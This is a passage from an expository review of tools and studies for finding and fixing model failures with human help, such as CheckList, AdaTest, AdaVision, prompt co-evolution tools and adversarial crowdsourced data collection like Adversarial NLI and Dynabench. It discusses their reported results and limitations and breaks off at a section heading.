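*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, extends the finding beyond anomaly detection. Kauffmann and colleagues used explanation methods built on layer-wise relevance propagation and concluded that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised models. A flaw in one of these models may do more harm than a flaw in a single classifier, because many systems can inherit it. A hospital that adapts a general image model to its own X-rays may label its images carefully and still end up with a system that relies on irrelevant marks. Its staff would have to check which features the finished system uses, since they had no part in training the original model.

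### Reshaping the internal representation

A person can try to change how a model arranges images internally instead of marking pixels. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geißler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that pauses training and displays the model's internal representation, or latent space, as a scatter plot. Each dot is an example, coloured by class, and a black border marks a wrong answer. The user can drag single dots or whole classes to new positions.

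The program records the user's changes to the centre of each class, the spread of its examples and the distances between classes. During the next round of training, it adds a penalty for departing from the user's arrangement, rather than moving the examples inside the model directly. The researchers gave this penalty and the ordinary loss equal weight, so that the user would guide the model without overriding what it learns from the data.

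Fourteen people used HILL to improve two partly trained models, one for classifying CIFAR-10 pictures and one for recognising physical activities from wearable sensors. They could adjust each plot four times. The best results were 87.3% on the pictures and 75% on the activities, 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. The worst results were also better than those from ordinary training.

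It is uncertain how much of this gain came from human knowledge. Participants used conflicting strategies. Many moved classes apart, while some brought similar ones, such as different animals, closer together. One participant separated similar classes and then tried the opposite. If almost any rearrangement improves accuracy, some of the benefit may come from the added penalty, which could encourage tidier clusters whatever the user does. A comparison with automatic or random rearrangements would help settle this.

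The experiment also did not test robustness. Participants saw the model's accuracy on the validation data after each round, and the researchers used the same data for the final comparison. Nobody tested the models on blurred pictures, new backgrounds or different sensors. A scatter plot is a poor way to identify a spurious feature. One participant wanted to move aeroplanes away from birds, two classes that people often photograph against the sky. Moving the dots trains the model to separate the classes, but not to ignore the sky, and the model could separate them using some other irrelevant cue.

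Geißler and colleagues recognise that users may impose their own biases on a model, and suggest showing users more clearly how each change affects it. To show whether a change improved robustness, that feedback would need to include accuracy on images without the suspected cue, as in the test with replaced leaf backgrounds.

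## Writing behavioural tests, with and without a language model's help

A behavioural test checks one ability of a model, such as understanding negation, using a set of inputs with stated expected outputs. Someone testing language software can often write inputs that the existing data lacks. This is harder with images: an engineer checking that a corrected model no longer relies on a photographer's tag needs photographs of horses without tags, and the existing data may contain few of them. The tester of language software doesn't need the training data or the model's internals, but has to choose which abilities to test, produce enough varied examples and know the right answers. Researchers have built several tools that divide this work between a person and a program.

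### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method adapted from software engineering. The tester fills in a grid with abilities that most language tasks require as rows and three types of test as columns. The abilities include vocabulary, negation, the order of events, tolerance of typing errors, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The failure rates in the table are for Google's commercial sentiment classifier in November 2019.

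| Type of test | What the tester expects | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The correct answer to a simple input | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | The same answer after an irrelevant change | Replacing one place name with another in a tweet | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A change in a stated direction, or none in the opposite one | Adding "You are lame" must not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

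Minimum functionality tests need every input to be labelled with the correct answer. The other two types compare the model's answers before and after a change to the input, so testers can run them on unlabelled text.

To produce many cases from one idea, the tester writes a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each gap. The program then generates every combination. Suppose the tester supplies two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"). This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all of which should be negative.

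| Negation | Sentences | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "didn't" | 6 | 3 |
| "can't say I" | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 12 | 9 |

The failure rate is 9/12, or 75%. A tester who had tried only "I didn't love the food" might have concluded that the classifier handles negation correctly. The rate also depends on the lists. Adding more phrases like "can't say I" would probably raise it, so the rate does not estimate how often the classifier will fail on customers' reviews.

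CheckList already used a language model, RoBERTa, in a small way. If the tester types "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggests words for the gap, such as "enjoyed" and "regret", and the tester sorts them into positive and negative.

The tests revealed failures that benchmark scores had not shown. BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews, were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. But when a template put neutral words between the negation and the positive word, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. The commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 98% of the time.

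### What the list of abilities and the templates contributed

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for one of those classifiers. The team already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis. In about five hours, the team thought of about 30 tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20 of them. The tests revealed many bugs the team had not known about. Some of the team's ideas, such as checking hashtags like "#IHateYou", were new to the researchers.

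A controlled study compared testing with and without parts of the method. Eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that judged whether two questions from the website Quora asked the same thing. Six received no further guidance, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list and the template tools. All eighteen wrote only minimum functionality tests. They rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a test as finding a bug if its rating was 3 or higher.

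| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools found almost three times as many bugs as those without guidance. Most of this gain came with the list of abilities, which added 3.3 bugs. Templates multiplied the number of cases by 40 but added only 0.7 more bugs, too small a difference to be reliable with six people in each group. The unguided participants never tested negation or the order of events, so the list seems to have helped mainly by reminding people what to test. Participants rated the bugs they found themselves, but a new person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical results overall.

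### AdaTest

A CheckList user still has to think of each sentence pattern. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave this task to GPT-3, a large language model. Their tool, AdaTest, works in a loop:

1. The person starts a topic with a few tests, such as neutral statements about identity that a sentiment classifier should not call negative.
2. The program puts about seven of the topic's tests into a prompt, favouring those on which the target model fails or nearly fails. GPT-3 continues the list with many new tests.
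3. The target model answers the new tests. The program scores each answer by how badly it fails, for example by the classifier's confidence in "negative", and sorts the tests by this score.
4. The person looks at the top few, discards invalid tests, keeps the good ones and sorts them into subtopics. The tests that the person keeps can then go into the next prompt.

In one session, none of the starting tests failed. The first round of suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's classifier labelled negative, and "I am tired of being silenced", which the person rejected because the sentence is negative. Such mistakes by GPT-3 are tolerable because a person checks every test before it counts.

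Repeating the loop moves the tests towards failure. One participant was looking for negative sentences that the classifier would label positive. The first suggestion the participant kept was "This is not good", for which the classifier's confidence in a positive label was 0. That confidence rose to 0.28 and then 0.6 with two later suggestions, both complaints about particular dishes, and reached 0.94 with "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

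Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning. Each participant completed eight tasks of eight minutes, starting from a given topic and four tests that the model passed. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. They also found many failures on two sentiment topics where CheckList's published tests had failure rates of only 4% and 0%. A small change of wording could make the classifier fail, as when it recognised "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral.

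In a second study, 24 people in the United States with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political statements that a content-moderation model would label toxic. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every statement themselves. Everyone used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the difference, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice alone could have raised the rate at most 2.5-fold, which would still leave AdaTest with a fourfold advantage.

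This study also showed that the language model could not supply the knowledge that comes from belonging to a group. Participants wrote test statements for their own political side and, by role-play, for the other. Six further people judged whether they could imagine themselves posting the statements written for their side, and accepted those by members of that side about twice as often as those by outsiders. A company that wants to know how a filter treats a particular group therefore needs testers from that group, even if a language model writes most of the sentences.

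### Repairing a model without creating new faults

Engineers can train a model on the tests it failed, but the first repair often overcorrects. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a classifier to stop treating neutral statements about immigration as negative, it classified almost all statements about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". They ran the testing loop again, found the new fault and trained the model on both sets of tests. Testing again requires new tests, because the model has been trained on the old ones.

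To measure the benefit, they repaired RoBERTa models on six topics for each of two tasks. They trained one version on CheckList's template sentences and the other on tests from repeated rounds of AdaTest. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test data | Before repair | CheckList sentences | AdaTest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs, same source as training data | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
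| Question pairs, different source | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, same source as training data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, different source | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Training on the CheckList sentences made the model much worse on question pairs from a different source, while training on the AdaTest tests improved it. AdaTest's sentences are more varied, but this does not fully explain the difference, because training on only the first round of AdaTest tests also tended to cause failures on other topics. The later rounds, in which a person looks for failures caused by the previous fix, seem to be essential.

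AdaTest also helped a team whose model detected tasks in emails and meeting notes. According to Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, the team had already spent three months developing the model, including testing it with CheckList and adding training data written by GPT-3. After the team used AdaTest for four hours, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.66 to 0.77 on new data. The team's earlier work probably helped, since its members knew the task well and had already used the same language model without AdaTest.

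### Forming and checking hypotheses with AdaTest++

AdaTest suggests tests that resemble existing ones, so users cannot directly ask for tests of a new idea. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaTest++, an extended version in which users can type such requests in ordinary language. They can also see all their topics in a tree, with the number of passes and failures in each, and mark a result as "Not sure" to reconsider later.

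Rastogi and colleagues also watched six experienced researchers of algorithmic harm use an early version. These experts started from known weaknesses, such as negation, or formed hypotheses from failures they came across. One saw a classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. Rastogi's team turned these strategies into editable prompts. In one, the user gives a sentence pattern and describes what should fill the gap, such as a slightly negative remark about an employee, and GPT-3 writes examples for testing the hypothesis.

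Six practitioners from a large technology company then used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, starting from 13 topics they were given. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, which also suggested the tests.

| Origin of failures (average per person) | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
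|---|---|---|
| Participant wrote the test | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3 varied existing tests | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3 followed an editable prompt | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| All failures | 27.6 | 19.6 |

Rastogi and colleagues report that GPT-3 generated 80% of the failures in the first task and 64% in the second, although the averages for the second task work out at 63%. These shares reflect only who wrote the sentences, so they leave out the ideas people contributed. For example, one participant drew on knowledge of gender bias to request neutral news sentences about female priests. GPT-3 wrote the two sentences that failed, but it would probably not have chosen the subject unprompted.

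Participants using AdaTest++ found 0.83 failures per minute on average. Rastogi and colleagues call this comparable to the 0.2 to 0.5 that earlier studies found with CheckList and the 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest. But some of these participants had to find their own topics, while those in the earlier studies were given a specific topic and a set of starting tests. The studies also tested different models, and people find failures faster in a weaker model. Ribeiro and Lundberg left out invalid tests and near-duplicates, whereas the AdaTest++ figures count every test that participants saved as a failure. A tester who saves ten sums that a bot gets wrong would therefore have a higher count than one who finds two unrelated faults in the same time. Testers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. One reported failure was the bot naming Radiohead as probably the best band, an answer that another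 tester might accept. Since nobody used the original AdaTest on these two tasks, the study cannot show whether the additions helped people find more failures.

The tool made hypotheses easier to test, but people still looked mainly for evidence that supported their hypotheses. One participant who suspected bias against Mormons asked only for sentences that showed such bias. Unbiased sentences about Mormons would have shown whether mentioning Mormons was enough to change the answer. Two others who thought the bot could not do arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. As with the zebra photographs in the study by Johnson and colleagues, a collection of failures cannot show how often the model succeeds on similar inputs. A tool could save passed tests automatically and show a pass rate for each hypothesis.

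### AdaVision

It is harder to write a photograph than a sentence. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, got around this by searching LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions. In their tool, AdaVision, the user types a topic such as "stop sign". The program uses CLIP to find matching images and runs the target model on them, and the user marks a few results as pass, fail or off-topic. The next search combines the description with images on which the model failed:

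query = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] × failure embedding + [sin(λα) / sin α] × description embedding

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings, and the program picks λ at random between 0 and 1. When λ is near 0, the search returns images that look like the earlier failures, and when it is near 1, images that match the description. A small classifier trained on the user's marks ranks likely failures first. GPT-3 suggests further topics, such as conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

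Forty people with graduate-level training tested strong models for image classification, object detection and captioning. Each spent one round of 15 to 20 minutes using AdaVision and another using a simpler version that searched only by description. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve of the 40 found at least two separate bugs with AdaVision, while one did with the simpler version. Participants found, for example, that Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

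The simpler version lacked the adaptive search, the automatic marking and the topic suggestions, so the study does not show how much each feature contributed. In a separate experiment that isolated the adaptive search, one of the researchers labelled the first 100 images retrieved for each of 12 topics. The search that used earlier failures found significantly more new failures.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, the slice discovery algorithm, using automatically generated captions for Domino's slices. They collected 50 new images for each topic and measured how often a large ImageNet classifier failed on them. The failure rate was 28.5% for AdaVision's topics and 7.3% or 8.6% for Domino's, depending on the captioning method. The comparison favours AdaVision because its users could revise a description after seeing more images, while nobody revised Domino's captions.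 The researchers had already excluded the captions that were nonsensical or did not mention the object, which made up a third or more of the total.

### Whether retraining fixed the image failures

Gao and colleagues retrained the classifier on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 AdaVision topics covering six kinds of object. For comparison, they retrained another copy on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects from LAION-5B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

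| Test images | Before | Ordinary pictures | AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the repaired topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Images of the same topics from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The six objects in five unfamiliar datasets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

Retraining on AdaVision images raised accuracy on new images from the repaired topics by 18.6 percentage points. Retraining on ordinary pictures of these objects produced just over half of this gain, so some of the improvement came from more training on the objects, and the rest depended on the failures that people had found.

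The repair did no measurable harm elsewhere, and overall accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. The 19 control topics were a stricter check, because the researchers chose topics where a crude repair would do damage. For instance, the classifier had mistaken lemons beside tea for consommé, a clear soup. If it had just learned to answer "lemon" more often, it would have got worse at recognising consommé. But the researchers could only check for side effects they had thought of, and they ran only one round of repair on six kinds of object. They warn that smaller models may be more likely to lose what they had learned.

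The method may also be less effective in specialist fields, because LAION-5B may contain few suitable medical or satellite images and CLIP probably represents such images less well. For object detection and captioning, marking an output as "fail" doesn't supply the correct answer, so someone must add it before retraining.

### Growing a test set while revising a model's instructions

Many developers now change a language model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, which takes seconds. *Data-Model Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) reports interviews with five practitioners who worked this way. The practitioners usually judged new instructions by looking at a few answers, and one said human reviewers could check results only about once a month. Their test sets were often informal lists of examples in a shared document.

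Lee and Kahng built a tool that adds to the test set each time a developer finds a failure. A language model writes inputs that the current instructions are likely to handle badly, and the developer marks each answer "good" or "bad". If an answer is bad, the developer explains why, and the tool writes three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies more widely. The tool then proposes a change to the instructions and runs the new version on every saved example. Another language model first judges the new answers, and the developer can overrule its judgements.

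In a study, 12 university students wrote instructions for moderating online comments, once with this tool and once with a basic editor in which they had to think of every example themselves. They had up to ten minutes each time. Afterwards, they labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions.

| | Basic editor | Co-evolution tool |
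|---|---|---|
| Examples in the test set | 7.17 | 13.42 |
| Versions of the instructions | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Words in the final instructions | 82.2 | 112.4 |
| Participants who put examples in the instructions | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Agreement with participants' labels (F1) | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The larger test sets are unsurprising, since checking two reasons automatically adds six examples. The evidence is weak on the more important question of whether the instructions produced the decisions participants wanted. Agreement rose by 0.10, but a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.0879). The study was small, and each comparison used only 20 comments, eight of which the researchers chose because they were borderline.

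The separate set of comments was necessary because a developer who revises instructions until they pass the saved examples can no longer use those examples as an independent test. Ribeiro and Lundberg faced the same problem when they trained on their tests. A growing test set can show that a revision has broken something that used to work, but the developer needs new cases to estimate how well the instructions will work on future comments.

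Lee and Kahng's participants also found it hard to choose between "good" and "bad" for borderline comments, a problem that the "Not sure" label in AdaTest++ was meant to address. One participant worried that some users would stop thinking for themselves and let the program judge for them.

### Whether suggestions narrow what people look for

A language model's suggestions may narrow the search for failures. AdaTest's prompts favour tests that have already exposed failures, so new suggestions tend to resemble those tests, and the user usually sees only the top few. If the language model rarely generates text about a subject, users may never see a test of it. Rastogi and colleagues expected AdaTest's suggestions to lack diversity for this reason, and one of Lee and Kahng's participants complained that the generated examples were too similar.

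People have generally found a wider range of errors with suggestions than without them. In one of Ribeiro and Lundberg's case studies, a bilingual speaker looked for gender errors in translations from English to Portuguese. Working alone, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and professions, and found four errors. With AdaTest, the speaker found 32 errors, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates. AdaVision's users were also more likely to find several separate bugs when they had suggestions. A person working alone tends to repeat a few patterns, so even unimaginative suggestions from a language model can add variety.

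These results mostly concern variety within a subject that someone has already chosen. The people who tested the question-answering bot at first drew on their own lives. One wrote sums because a children's mathematics book was lying nearby, and another asked about restaurants in Seattle. Later, the participants took more ideas from the suggestions. A team could keep both sources by asking testers to write down their own ideas before they see any suggestions.

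A program can also search in a way that depends less on resemblance to known failures. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) describes CoDev, which trains a small model on one user's examples of a single concept, such as the rule that mentioning a religion is neither positive nor negative. GPT-3 then writes sentences on which this small model and the main model disagree, and the user decides which model is right. Since both models can make the same mistake, the program sometimes shows the user sentences on which they agree. When Khani and Ribeiro compared CoDev with AdaTest using data and concepts from the AdaTest study, CoDev revealed more bugs, which suggests that AdaTest's search had missed some failures. But CoDev can find a failure only if GPT-3 can reach it through a chain of similar sentences, starting from the user's examples.

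None of these studies measured what a group of testers missed collectively. Suggestions could help each person find more failures but lead everyone to the same ones, so that ten testers with suggestions would find fewer distinct faults in total than ten without. To test this, researchers could plant a varied set of faults in a model, give suggestions to half of the testers, and count the distinct faults each half finds.

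## Crowdworkers writing questions to fool a model

A few testers looking for failures will miss many topics, even with a language model's suggestions. In adversarial data collection, researchers instead pay hundreds of people to write inputs while a model answers live, and reward them when the model gets one wrong. The examples can serve as a test or as training data. They are hard by design, which suits a test, but it is less clear that training on them makes a model better at answering the questions people ordinarily ask.

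### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used this method for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a passage and a separate sentence, the hypothesis. It decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis true ("entailment"), makes it false ("contradiction") or leaves the matter open ("neutral"). Each round of collection had four steps:

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label.
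2. The model answered at once, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
3. If the model was wrong, the worker suggested why, and two other people checked the label. A third settled any disagreement. The worker earned a bonus if the checkers confirmed the label.
4. The researchers trained a new model on the collected examples, including those the old model had got right, and began the next round against the new model.

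One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are "good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model answered "entailment". One checker thought the correct label was "neutral", and the third checker agreed with the worker.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with more training |
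| Training examples collected | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages used before. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell further, to 6.9%.

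Training on the new examples improved RoBERTa's accuracy on the new tests without lowering it on the old ones. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 73.8% on the first round's test set, from 24.2% to 48.9% on the second and from 22.4% to 44.4% on the third. Guessing would score about 33%. However, a version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses, without the passages, did almost as well on the last two sets, scoring 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tests. It also means that much of the improvement in those rounds could come from habits in how people phrase true and false hypotheses.

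The test sets are also biased against the models that people were trying to fool, because they contain only those models' confirmed errors. On the third set, the RoBERTa models that the workers had faced scored 20.4%. BERT, a weaker model on ordinary benchmarks, scored 33.4% after training on data from the same two earlier rounds. Comparing the two models on this set alone would wrongly suggest that BERT is better.

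### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into an open-source website where people try to fool models. It started with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The site can show users which words most affected the model's answer, much as a saliency map does for an image.

Checkers confirmed model errors on 35% of 19,975 examples for sentiment analysis, which many developers considered solved, and on 43.9% of 41,255 examples for hate speech. Like CheckList's failure rates, these figures do not estimate how often a model fails in everyday use.

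For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues hired and trained analysts, because recognising hate requires knowledge of context. After four rounds, the model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of behavioural tests, and outperformed the models tested in the HateCheck paper.

The method is expensive. According to Kiela and colleagues, an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets. They argue the extra cost may be worthwhile if the examples remain difficult for longer. They also acknowledge that writers may concentrate on one weakness of the current model, so that the next model loses what earlier models learned. They propose continuing to test on every earlier round and on good fixed test sets, and having people write examples to fool several models at once.

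### A randomised experiment

Comparing an adversarial dataset with an existing ordinary one can mislead, because the writers, passages and pay usually differ too. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by randomly assigning writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA (another language model of similar design) or to write questions without a model. Of the 984 workers who took part, 741 wrote questions.

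All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. For each passage, a worker wrote five questions and highlighted the answers in the text. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage, which was meant to come to about $15 an hour. Workers trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay for that passage. A separate group of workers checked about 20% of the questions. If at least a fifth of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the researchers discarded all of that writer's questions. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

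Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets with the same number of questions about each passage. If two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, one training set received those two, another received two chosen at random from the same five, and a third received two chosen at random from the questions written without a model. Comparing the sets shows whether any effect comes from trying to fool the model or from succeeding. The BERT sets had about 11,300 questions each, and the ELECTRA sets about 14,600.

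The researchers trained three models on each set, repeating every run ten times. They tested the models on three adversarial datasets from an earlier project and on 12 datasets from a public competition. Their main measure was exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. The table averages their published results for RoBERTa trained on the BERT sets. It lists DROP, one of the 12 competition datasets, separately because DROP's creators also collected it adversarially.

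| Training questions | Three adversarial datasets | DROP | Other 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 33.5 | 38.1 | 43.0 |
| Written without a model | 24.3 | 24.4 | 45.7 |

Training on adversarial questions clearly improved RoBERTa's performance on other adversarial questions. Kaushik and colleagues report that the largest gain from questions that had fooled BERT was 9.3 points, although the scores in their table (30.2 and 20.0) differ by 10.2. On the other 11 datasets, the same questions gave scores an average of 7.4 points lower than ordinary questions did. When the researchers trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the 12 competition datasets. The benefit on adversarial tests was less consistent for other pairs of models, and ELECTRA gained nothing from questions written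 to fool ELECTRA.

Most of the harm to RoBERTa came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Training on a random sample of all the attempts lowered its score by 2.6 points on the 11 datasets and helped just as much on the adversarial ones. A team that has paid for adversarial questions should therefore also train on the valid ones that failed to fool the model.

Adding ordinary data did not fully solve the problem. RoBERTa scored 47.4 on the 11 datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered this to 42.1, while adding the random sample of attempts left it almost unchanged, at 47.1. In both cases the adversarial score rose from 26.7 to 37. A developer who expects hostile users may want that improvement, and adding the random sample provides it with much less loss on the 11 datasets.

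### Why the questions are a skewed sample

The questions a model fails on overrepresent its weak areas compared with the questions people ask. Suppose users ask 500 questions about dates and 500 that need arithmetic, and a model fails on 5% of the date questions and 45% of the arithmetic ones. A dataset of these errors would have 25 date questions and 225 arithmetic questions, making it 90% arithmetic, compared with 50% of what users asked. Workers who notice the weakness will write even more arithmetic questions, since those earn the bonus.

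In data collected by Kaushik and colleagues, questions beginning with "when" or "who" became rarer when workers tried to fool BERT. In matched sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of the attempts to fool BERT and 50 of the questions that did fool it. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers asked for them less often. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore has fewer examples to learn from of a kind of question that users may often ask.

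The subject matter also changes as the model improves. In Adversarial NLI, 38% of the first-round examples that Nie and colleagues analysed involved numbers or quantities. By the third round, that share had fallen to 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures), and more examples relied on word meanings and wordplay.

Some workers also wrote questions that no ordinary user would ask, such as which number in the passage was one less than the largest. The instructions ruled out questions about the passage's structure, and checkers removed most of them, but some remained in the final data.

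### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, so their workers never faced a model that had been retrained on examples that fooled it. With more rounds, workers would have to keep finding new weaknesses, and the combined data might cover the task more evenly. Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this idea with 20 rounds of natural language inference in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021).

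To make so many rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten passages, taken from old books. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. About 7,000 hypotheses per group remained after checking, including those that had not fooled a model.

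Wallace and colleagues, with five other specialists, then wrote 1,000 test hypotheses about the same passages without a model to fool. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated opponent was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. The model trained on data from a fixed opponent scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

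The adversarial hypotheses used a wider range of words and more complex sentences. They also contained fewer clues to the labels. A model given only the hypotheses predicted 75.4% of the labels correctly in the ordinary data, but 69.7% in the data collected with the updated opponent. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that a small number of them was still better value than many ordinary ones.

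This result is compatible with the randomised experiment, because the two teams tested different things. Wallace and colleagues measured accuracy on new hypotheses about familiar passages. On unfamiliar text from two existing benchmarks, all three methods left the model's accuracy about where it was before the new training. Their early rounds also agree with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that ordinary data can be better in the short term.

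The adversarial data in the randomised experiment usually made models worse on unfamiliar text, while the 20 rounds made no difference. Wallace and colleagues kept the hypotheses that had failed to fool the model, and in the randomised experiment, mixing failed questions with successful ones did much less harm than using successful ones alone. They also started with a model already trained on three large inference datasets. They hope that 20 rounds over thousands of passages would improve performance on new text, but nobody has shown this, and their ten passages are too few to show whether they would.

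### Editing a text until its label changes

People can also supply training data without trying to fool a model. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked workers to edit positive film reviews to make them negative and negative ones to make them positive, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcasm, or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic.

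The edits indirectly supply the same kind of knowledge as marking a photographer's tag as irrelevant. Suppose most reviews of horror films in the training data are negative, so a classifier learns to associate the word "horror" with negative reviews. If every such review also has a positive version that still mentions horror, the word appears equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either, even if the worker doesn't know that the classifier uses it.

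The training set contained 1,707 original reviews and an edited version of each. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network trained from scratch.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A network trained on the original reviews did little better than guessing on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. Training on both versions fixed this without lowering accuracy on the originals, though it also gave the network twice as many reviews to learn from. BERT did better on the edited reviews. But on natural language inference, its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when workers had edited the passages, and training on both versions improved it.

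Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65. The whole study, including the inference data, cost $10,778. Two people rarely made the same edits to a review. On a scale where 100% means identical positions, their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average and by only 16.2% in the longest reviews. There are many ways to reverse a review's sentiment, so one edited version shows the model only some of the wording that matters.

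The same workers edited the training and test reviews under the same instructions, so these scores do not show that the models are robust to new sources. Later evidence is mixed. The randomised study cites work in which models trained on edited texts generalised better to other sources, while Kiela and colleagues cite a 2020 study of natural language inference that found no such advantage.

Minimal edits may also change too little of the text. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while changing their sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar sources, and in some settings the rewrites worked better than human edits. A person may therefore not need to write every counterfactual, but someone still has to decide what the label means and check that the new text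 fits it.

Editing can also make adversarial collection less artificial. In the Dynabench sentiment task, some workers received a sentence from a real review and changed it to fool the model. Their sentences were more varied than those of workers who wrote from scratch. The randomised study recommends the same approach for questions, because a real question gives the writer a natural starting point.

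### Helping the writers

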